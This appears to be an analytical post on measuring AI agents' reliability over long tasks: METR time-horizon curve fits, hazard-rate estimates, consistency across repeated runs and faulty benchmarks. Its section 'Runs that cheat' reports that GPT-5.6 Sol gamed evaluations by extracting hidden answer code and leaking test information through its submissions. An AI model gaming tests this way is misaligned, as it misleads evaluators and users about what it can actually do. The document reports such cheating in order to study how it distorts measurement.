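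The fitted human curve is still a poor guide to what people can do reliably. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a κ of 0.37, it puts the human 99% horizon at 0.06 seconds. Hilton's log-logistic fit, with a slope of 0.56, puts it at about 1.5 seconds. Skilled people do some longer tasks with 99% reliability, at least when they care about the result and check their work.

Many of the contractors' failures had little to do with errors building up over a long task. Kwa and colleagues report that some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The incentives in METR's payment scheme added to these failures.

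Failures of this kind can lower κ considerably. If 30% of human attempts failed for such reasons at every task length (an invented figure), the success rate among the remaining attempts would be 71% instead of 50% at 1.5 hours, and 29% instead of 20% at 12 hours. Fitting a Weibull curve to these corrected points raises κ from 0.41 to 0.63. The corrected value is within Hamilton's range for leading AI models, so abandoned attempts alone could account for most of the apparent difference between people and machines.

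Differences between people could have a similar effect. The human curve combines many contractors, while each AI curve describes a single model. Ord pointed out that if every contractor had a constant hazard rate, but some were much more skilled than others, the combined curve would still fall more slowly than an exponential. The weaker contractors would fail on all but the shortest tasks, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

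The human data therefore show that the success rate of METR's contractors fell slowly with task length under METR's conditions, but not that people recover from errors better than AI agents. To test that, researchers would need people who were motivated to finish to attempt the same tasks several times, so that differences between people could be separated from changes in the hazard rate.

### Where the curves agree and where they part

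Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted about equally well. Each fitted better for seven AI models, and an analysis that pooled the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. When he reran the analysis in February on newer METR data, the two curves still fitted about equally well. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that they also did similarly well at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

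The tie is unsurprising, because the Weibull and log-logistic curves give almost the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, they diverge quickly. Hamilton reports that the Weibull horizon becomes 10 times and then 100 times shorter than the log-logistic one as the required success rate rises, but he gives that rate as 99.9% for both figures, evidently by mistake.

The true curve may not have any of these smooth shapes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty grows with human time without assuming a shape, and found that it barely increased between two minutes and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Moving a horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is then much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 99% horizon inside the flat region could move a long way after a small improvement in the agent or a small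 change in the data.

METR also has few tasks at the lengths where the curves disagree. No task in its suite exceeds 30 hours, so the suite can't test whether success on a 48-hour task is 6% or 23%. At the short end, most SWAA tasks take two to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the 99% horizons of 37 seconds and 3.7 minutes both fall in the gap between them.

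## Do agents fail at random or on particular tasks?

Suppose two agents each succeed in 50% of their runs on the same set of day-long tasks. The first has a 50% chance on every task, while the second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. If both attempt every task twice, the first succeeds both times on 25% of the tasks and the second on 50%. If they attempt every task four times, the first succeeds at least once on 94% of the tasks and the second still on 50%.

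A success-rate curve shows only the average, so both agents are at the same point on it, but they need different remedies. Repeated attempts help the first agent a great deal, as long as something can pick out the correct results. They don't help the second, so its user has to find out which tasks it fails and either give those to a person or supply whatever the agent is missing. A user who knows which half of the day-long tasks the second agent can do can safely leave those to it without checking the results, but would have to check every result from the first agent.

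### Comparing runs of the same task

Let *p* be an agent's probability of success on one particular task, which can differ from the average for tasks of that length. The probability that two separate runs of the task both succeed is *p*². Averaged over tasks, this is pass^2, or pass^k for *k* runs. It depends on how much tasks differ:

pass^2 = (average p)² + variance of p between tasks

This is 0.25 + 0 for the first agent and 0.25 + 0.25 for the second, whose variance of 0.25 is the largest possible with an average of 50%.

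Researchers can estimate pass^2 without knowing any task's *p*. If an agent passes four of six runs on a task, both runs succeed in six of the 15 possible pairs, so the estimate for that task is 40%.

Nguyen and Fithian checked how often METR's repeated runs of one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, as the fitted curve assumes, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets of runs. That figure is high because many of METR's tasks are far shorter or far longer than an agent's horizon. The actual figure was 83%.

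In their statistical model, the extra agreement has two sources. Some tasks are harder for every AI model than the time they take humans would suggest, and a particular agent may do unusually well or badly on a particular task. In both cases, researchers learn less from rerunning an old task than from running a new one. But identical results across runs don't prove that *p* is 0 or 1, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task passes six runs in a row 53% of the time.

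### Everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. It ran the models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated each task three times in each combination. On average, a single run succeeded 44.4% of the time, at least one of the three runs succeeded on 61.2% of tasks, and all three succeeded on 28.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest average, the figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%.

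A second benchmark, MacAgentBench, has 676 tasks in Mac applications. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but only 58.6% in all four.

The table splits the tasks in these results into those an agent always, sometimes or never succeeded at. The last row gives the split for an imaginary agent whose chance of success on every task equals GPT-6 Astra's average success rate.

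| | Every run succeeded | Mixed | Every run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, average of all setups (3 runs) | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (3 runs) | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| MacAgentBench, best setup (4 runs) | 59% | 27% | 15% |
| Equal 62.5% chance on every task (3 runs) | 24% | 70% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra is therefore closer to the agent that always fails the same tasks than to the one that fails at random. Calculating from its three published rates, about 63% of the variance in its results came from differences between tasks and 37% from differences between runs of the same task. But it also failed at least once on about a third of the tasks it solved at least once, so a single success is weak evidence that it will solve the same task again.

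Some of the variation between runs comes from the grading. A language model graded 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks, and when it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, Koc and colleagues found that six received both a pass and a fail. MacAgentBench instead uses a script that checks the computer's final state and always grades it the same way. About a quarter of its tasks still had mixed results, so inconsistent grading can't be the whole explanation.

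Failures on particular tasks can have narrow causes. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152, mostly because they failed to name the files that supported their choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in the Codex scaffold failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in the OpenClaw scaffold. These failures would not matter to a user who needed only the restaurant, and changing the scaffold could fix most of them without a better model.

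MacAgentBench provides another example, in which ready-made recipes raised *p* only on the tasks they covered. OpenClaw includes these recipes for common chores, such as managing reminders. According to Help Net Security, Claude running in OpenClaw solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe, while an agent working only from screenshots solved 55.9% of them. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it.

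### Consistency at zero temperature

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 AI models five times on each of 191 tasks from two benchmarks. 165 of the tasks come from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and the other 26 are airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero where possible. For those models, the remaining variation came from technical details, such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults.

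Their consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's chance of solving a task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never solves each task and 0 if it has an even chance on every task. They judged all the models to have low consistency, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Agents tended to choose similar types of actions in each run but in a different order.

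According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same work, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that fails every task, so a weak model can look consistent by always failing. Using few runs can also inflate the score. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task scores about 0.2 on average, not 0, because some tasks end up with mostly successes or mostly failures by luck.

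These results are compatible with the high agreement between runs in METR's data. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, so most are either easy or far too hard for any given agent, and repeated runs differ mainly on the tasks in between. A benchmark with more of its tasks near an agent's limit will produce more mixed results.

Identical runs also leave out the changes in wording that users will introduce. Rabanser and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each task's instructions and found that some models' success rates fell noticeably when only the wording changed, even though most models handled simulated technical faults, such as tool errors, well. A person who asks for the same thing in slightly different words each week may therefore see less consistent results than pass^k suggests.

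### Why the curve cannot show a falling hazard

Hamilton's values of κ below 1 also need not mean that the hazard rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

In an invented example, suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its chance of success halves with every 48 hours of human time on easy tasks and with every three hours on hard ones, so the hazard rate is constant within each group.

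| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 24 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 48 hours | 50% | almost 0 | 25% |

From the averages alone, the hazard rate seems to fall from about 12% per hour at the start to 1.6% per hour at 24 hours. The agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are almost all on easy ones, where its hazard rate was low from the start. A Weibull curve through the three-hour and 24-hour averages has a κ of about 0.57.

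The within-task shape *k* is the equivalent of κ for progress through a single task, and in this example it is exactly 1. Zhao showed that a Weibull curve with a given κ can come from tasks with any *k* equal to κ or higher, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The same holds for a log-logistic curve, with the slope β in place of κ. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

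A log-logistic curve can exclude a falling hazard only if its slope is 1 or more, which requires the 80% horizon to be at least a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. METR reported 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, so its curves don't settle whether the hazard falls.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can help, because each new run of a task has the same difficulty as the last. Zhao assumes that an agent's probability of success on a task is

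p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here *t* is the human time, *s* is a fixed time scale and *Z* is a multiplier that is larger for harder tasks. The probability that two runs both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Averaged over tasks, pass^2 at one length therefore equals the single-run success rate at 2^(1/*k*) times that length.

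With a constant hazard rate, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rate rises during a task, doing two one-hour tasks is safer, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first. Requiring two successes then shortens the 50% horizon by less than a factor of two. If the hazard rate falls, requiring two successes shortens the horizon by more than a factor of two. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the horizon for two successes would be 6 hours with a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), 8.5 hours with a rising one (*k* = 2) and 5 hours with a falling one (*k* = 0.8).

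Zhao applied this idea to two public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 (170 tasks) and the newer TH1.1 (228 tasks). The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. In the main analyses, no AI model in either release had a 95% confidence interval for *k* entirely below 1, so the data contain no clear sign of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence that there isn't one.

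There were signs of a rising hazard among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had an interval for *k* entirely above 1.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with times from human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with times estimated by experts | not available | 0 of 6 |

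The second row compares runs from different batches to remove the effect of faults shared within a batch. For example, a server problem that ruined every run started one afternoon would make those runs agree, and *k* would look too high. Faults that persist across batches can still have this effect.

The last two rows weaken the newer result considerably. The signs of a rising hazard in TH1.1 appear only when the analysis combines tasks that METR timed with tasks whose length an expert estimated. Smaller samples have wider intervals, which explains part of the change, but the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median of 1/*k* was 0.66 with both kinds of task, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Zhao could not determine whether mixing the two kinds of task creates a false effect or errors in the human times hide a real one.

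### What the hazard estimates assume

Zhao's method requires the spread of task difficulty to be the same at every length. This could easily fail, since METR's shortest tasks are single steps and its longest are research projects. The method also requires the average success rate to follow a log-logistic curve. Finally, the number of runs per task must not depend on difficulty in certain ways. For example, if researchers repeated the hard long tasks more often than the others, the estimate of *k* would be wrong. Zhao lists these conditions and says the data can't verify them.

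As a partial check, estimates from pairs of runs should agree with estimates from groups of three if the statistical model is right. The two estimates differed significantly for five of 20 AI models in TH1.1, but for only one of the ten with long horizons. Errors in the human times probably don't explain the high values of *k*, because ordinary measurement error makes *k* look lower than it is.

Even if *k* is above 1, the hazard rate does not necessarily rise during a task. Inferring that it does assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task followed by another hour of the same kind of work. METR's two-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour tasks, and they may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Errors that build up during a run would also produce a *k* above 1. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test agents repeatedly on the same task cut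 off at several lengths.

### How much of the tail comes from averaging

In a preprint posted in October 2026 and not yet refereed, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured the effect of requiring four successes in a row. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría used the same METR data and found that the requirement shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 in TH1.0 and 2.39 in TH1.1, averaged over models. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to about 5 hours.

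If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the horizon would shrink much more. For all four runs to succeed half the time, each would need an 84% chance of success, and with a slope of 0.87, the 84% horizon is nearly seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. The actual loss is smaller because an agent that succeeds once on a task is probably good at that task. Merlet Echavarría interprets the result as a gap in reliability. In Zhao's model, the result corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, whereas a constant hazard rate would shorten the horizon by a factor of four.

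The same reasoning applies to the 99% horizon, which is only about 20 seconds in Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 50% horizon is 11 hours. But the slope of that fit and its *k* of about 1.9 also imply that the agent would succeed at least 99% of the time on about a fifth of 11-hour tasks, and less than 1% of the time on about a third.

These shares are calculated from the model, not measured. Even with the slope held fixed, the share of highly reliable 11-hour tasks ranges from 8% to 33% across Zhao's confidence interval for *k*. The shares still suggest that an agent with a long tail isn't necessarily unreliable on every long task. It may be very reliable on some of them, while a few unexpectedly hard tasks lower the average at every length. A user would then gain more from knowing which tasks those are than from a modest increase in the average success rate.

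### Can agents tell which tasks they will fail?

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They then paired every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. An agent that can't tell successes from failures scores 50%, and one that always can scores 100%.

On the airline tasks, recent models generally did better on this measure than older ones. On GAIA, they showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest did worse. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on structured tasks than on open-ended ones, which could also explain this difference. Many long tasks are open-ended, so the GAIA results are probably the better guide to them, although GAIA's questions take much less than a day's work.

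Errors in a benchmark can make an agent's self-assessment look worse than it is. An earlier study found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If an agent correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key and says it succeeded, it is counted as an overconfident failure, and it will be marked wrong in every run. After the faulty tasks were removed, confidence matched success better for almost all the models, but consistency did not reliably improve.

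Users with recurring work can keep a record of which jobs an agent has completed correctly, so they don't have to rely on its confidence. For a new task that would take a person a day, the user has no such record, only the average success rate and the agent's own assessment.

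## Can present tests measure 99% reliability?

Researchers have so far obtained 99% horizons by extending a fitted curve into a region with few tasks. A direct measurement would count an agent's failures on tasks of each length and find the longest tasks on which it succeeds 99 times in 100. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that existing benchmarks can't support such a measurement. He estimated that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty or incorrectly graded.

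### Why 300 tasks

Kwa doesn't derive the number, but a standard calculation leads to it. If an agent fails a share *q* of all tasks of a certain length, its chance of passing *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tasks, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An agent that fails more than 1% of the time is therefore unlikely to pass all 300 tasks, so passing all of them puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

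An agent that is exactly 99% reliable would usually not pass this test, because it would fail about three of the 300 tasks. Even one failure raises the upper bound to 1.6%. An agent has an even chance of completing all 300 tasks only if its failure rate is about 0.23%. Researchers would need about 1,900 tasks to give an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below 1%.

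METR's TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks spread across lengths from one second to 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where the best models' 50% horizons fell that year. An agent that passed all 14 could still have a failure rate of 19%.

Running each task more often doesn't solve the problem, since repeated runs of one task usually have the same result. Adding similar tasks has the same limitation. METR's tasks belong to 79 families, some with as many as 20 variants. Even if all the tasks were the same length and an agent passed every one, the upper bound on its failure rate for a new family would be 3.7%.

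The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work a user cares about. Kwa warns that a less diverse set could leave out the type of task that the agent would fail in actual use.

A direct test takes more human time when the 99% horizon is longer. One person could complete 300 four-minute tasks in 20 hours, but 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a working year, and METR prefers several successful attempts at each task. Timing people is therefore practical while 99% horizons are short, but takes longer as agents improve. Whatever the horizon, someone must also write 300 different tasks and a scoring program for each.

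### Broken tasks

If 2% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, a flawless agent would score 98% at every task length, and its 99% horizon, read directly from the scores, would be zero. A log-logistic fit would hide the problem, because that curve always rises above 99% at some short length.

Two audits by OpenAI suggest that faults are much more common than this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code to pass tests it can't see. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

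OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. It followed a slowdown in the best scores, which had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of these problems (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set.

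Many of the faulty tests required details that the description left out. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. Another set covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen some of the solutions in training.

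OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a human researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

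If all of those tasks were impossible, no agent could score much more than 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy. Their tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Faulty tests can therefore make an agent look either more or less reliable than it is.

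METR designs its tasks by hand instead of collecting them from project histories, which may avoid many of these faults. But three broken tasks in 300 would lower a perfect agent's score to 99%. Researchers could inspect the three failures by hand to see whether the agent or the test was wrong, but they would have to inspect the other 297 results to find wrongly accepted solutions.

### How easy tasks change the whole curve

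Researchers have too few tasks to measure the tail directly, so they rely on the fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can change the curve's whole shape.

The fitting procedure chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose an agent fails two of 20 runs on very short tasks. A steep curve might predict 99.9% success on them and a shallow curve 95%. That result is about 1,000 times more probable under the shallow curve, so the procedure may choose it even if the steep curve fits the longer tasks better.

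A log-logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't bend downwards at the short end alone. Fitting failures on easy tasks flattens the whole curve, which usually lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Results on tasks that take several days might keep the 50% horizon from rising, but METR's suite has no such tasks.

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tested this using Claude Opus 4.6's results. He changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task of less than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. It fell even though the results had improved, because the curve could now be steeper.

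The 99% horizon changes even more. A log-logistic curve through the model's 50% and 80% horizons puts its 99% horizon at about 19 seconds before the alteration and about four minutes after it.

Barry's alteration is an experiment rather than a correction. Some of the failures on short tasks may be caused by flaws in the tasks, but the rest are the most direct evidence available about the tail. A better method would let those remaining failures lower the short end of the curve without affecting its estimate for 12-hour tasks.

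Results on longer tasks can distort the curve too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours, of which there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. METR staff replied that the exponential growth in horizons over time doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and one of them showed that a quite different fit produced the same trend. This supports the trend across many AI models, but the tail of an individual model's curve is still sensitive to the fit.

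### How far the estimates move

Barry also fitted about ten other curves, including the Weibull and several with no fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the estimated 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the estimated 80% horizon by up to 100%.

A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently adds more noise than information. Comparisons between the tails of individual models' curves depend on those separate slopes, so they are doubtful.

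Another of Barry's curves has a ceiling of 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on even the easiest tasks. He based this loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If he had used the once-in-100 rate, the ceiling would have been 99%, and the curve could not have risen above that for even the shortest task. So whether an agent has a 99% horizon at all can depend on an assumption that METR's data are too sparse to test.

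Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. Where METR relied on an expert's estimate, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, and Barry said in an online discussion that about five of the longest 30 tasks were timed from human attempts.

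Errors in recorded task times tend to make the fitted curve too shallow. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, so success on those tasks makes an agent look more capable than it is. At the short end, if the recorded time for a hard task is too short, failing it looks like failing an easy task.

Barry tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For leading models, this suggests the 50% horizon should be about 30% shorter, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The 80% horizon should perhaps be 20% longer, with a range of zero to 50%. As a simpler check, he capped every task at eight hours, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

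The table shows how much these choices matter for Claude Opus 4.6. The first two columns contain Barry's results or figures calculated from the percentage changes he reports. The last column extends a log-logistic curve drawn through each pair of horizons.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
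| Tasks under 15 minutes scored as successes | 9 hours | over 2 hours | about 4 minutes |
| Same slope for all AI models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 51 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 71 seconds |

The 50% horizons differ by less than a factor of two, and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 12. The row for private tasks leaves out the roughly 15% of the suite that METR has published. Most of the reduction in that row comes from leaving out the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

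### The dispute over 80% horizons

Researchers also disagree about the 80% horizon, even though it lies in a range where METR has many tasks. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's figures were roughly ten times too high.

Moss used a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly picked task of that length.

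The two agree at 50%, where unusually easy and hard tasks cancel out. At higher success rates, hard tasks have more effect than easy ones. If an agent has a 95% chance on an average task, an easier task can add at most five percentage points, but a harder one can subtract 50 or more.

In Moss's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported 15 minutes, which Moss took to be roughly a typical horizon. Moss argued that users should care about the marginal horizon, because they can't assume their next task will be of average difficulty.

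Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already lower it. It doesn't estimate the average difficulty of tasks of that length, which it would need for a typical horizon. Barry agreed with Kwa about METR's method and with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target. But in his own statistical model, the marginal 80% horizons of recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long.

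Barry thought the difference might come from the tasks without human timings, whose lengths experts had guessed. Moss estimated a single spread of difficulty from all tasks, so a wrong guess about a task's length looked like unusual difficulty. This widened the spread and lowered the marginal horizon. Barry calculated his horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over the differences between tasks. Kwa's argument seems stronger, because a curve fitted to every result at each length does estimate the average success rate, as long as its shape is roughly right.

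The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore doesn't hold in its original form, but the estimates still differ widely. For the newest AI model in Moss's analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read the marginal 80% horizon as about five minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes, which Barry's doubling would raise to nearly an hour and a half. Moss said that without better data on how long tasks take humans, 80% horizons depend heavily on a statistician's starting assumptions.

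### Minutes that measure little

Even a precise 99% horizon might be hard to interpret, because the flexible difficulty curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted for 26 AI models is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Models with 50% horizons of four and 15 minutes therefore have similar probabilities of success at every task length.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach, which assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Most of the improvement came from AI models with 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide, so the finding barely changes their 50% horizons. It matters more for their 99% horizons, because several of the estimates in the table above lie in or near the flat region.

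Nguyen and Fithian also converted each AI model's estimated ability directly into minutes, without using the flexible curve, and the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability well even where they don't reliably predict which tasks an agent will complete.

### Runs that cheat

Scoring becomes harder when an agent passes a test without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

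The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left several informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

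Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for somebody who wants the work done, since an agent that finds the answer in the test files hasn't shown that it can produce one. But this works only if the evaluators detect the cheating. If an agent appears to pass 99% of tasks but cheats unnoticed on one in 50 of them, its real success rate is about 97%. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often an agent cheats, so the same model might cheat more or less often in a user's own system.

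### Other kinds of work

METR's results come mostly from software and research tasks. Kwa reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Kwa expected one, since price should roughly reflect the hours of work, and says he still doesn't know why it is missing.

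Success rates also vary within a single organisation's work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's estimates of how often its agents completed internal research tasks without help. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure were in between, at 69%, 58% and 43%. Some of the variation could come from differences in task length, since these figures don't compare tasks that take humans the same time.

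Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real research. He blames the need for automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. METR's updated suite of November 2026 includes more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

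A small share of difficult tasks can keep an agent below 99% reliability. If 3% of a user's tasks involve reading a screen and the agent fails half of those, it fails 1.5% of all tasks even if it never fails on the rest. Making the tasks shorter wouldn't help unless it also made the screen easier to read.

Users who have one kind of recurring job can test an agent on that job alone. If they check 300 varied examples and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that job is about 1%. The result holds only while the jobs and the agent stay the same, so a user who switches to a new model has to repeat the test.

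## Is reliability on long tasks improving, and when might 99% follow?

New models arrive every few months, so reliability measurements soon go out of date. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR had warned that its previous suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. According to a press account of the update, recent models' horizons are about a working week.

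Horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Models have improved at designing AI evaluations, although METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that depend on judgement to remain hard to establish.

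### Moving the curve or shortening the tail

An agent's 99% horizon can grow because the whole success-rate curve moves to longer tasks, or because the curve becomes steeper, which shortens the tail. For the 12-hour agent with a slope of 0.87, doubling the 50% horizon would raise the extrapolated 99% horizon about as much as increasing the slope to 1.

Most of the evidence suggests that the success-rate curve is shifting toward longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, found that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and followed a similar trend. METR expects the same of true horizons at higher reliability levels, though it doesn't measure them.

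Hamilton's fits also suggest that the curve's shape has changed little, since κ stayed roughly the same as models improved. Barry found that using a single slope for all models gives the best predictions, which also suggests a stable shape. Individual slopes may still differ by amounts too small to estimate from the available tasks.

The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, since the extra successes make the curve shallower.

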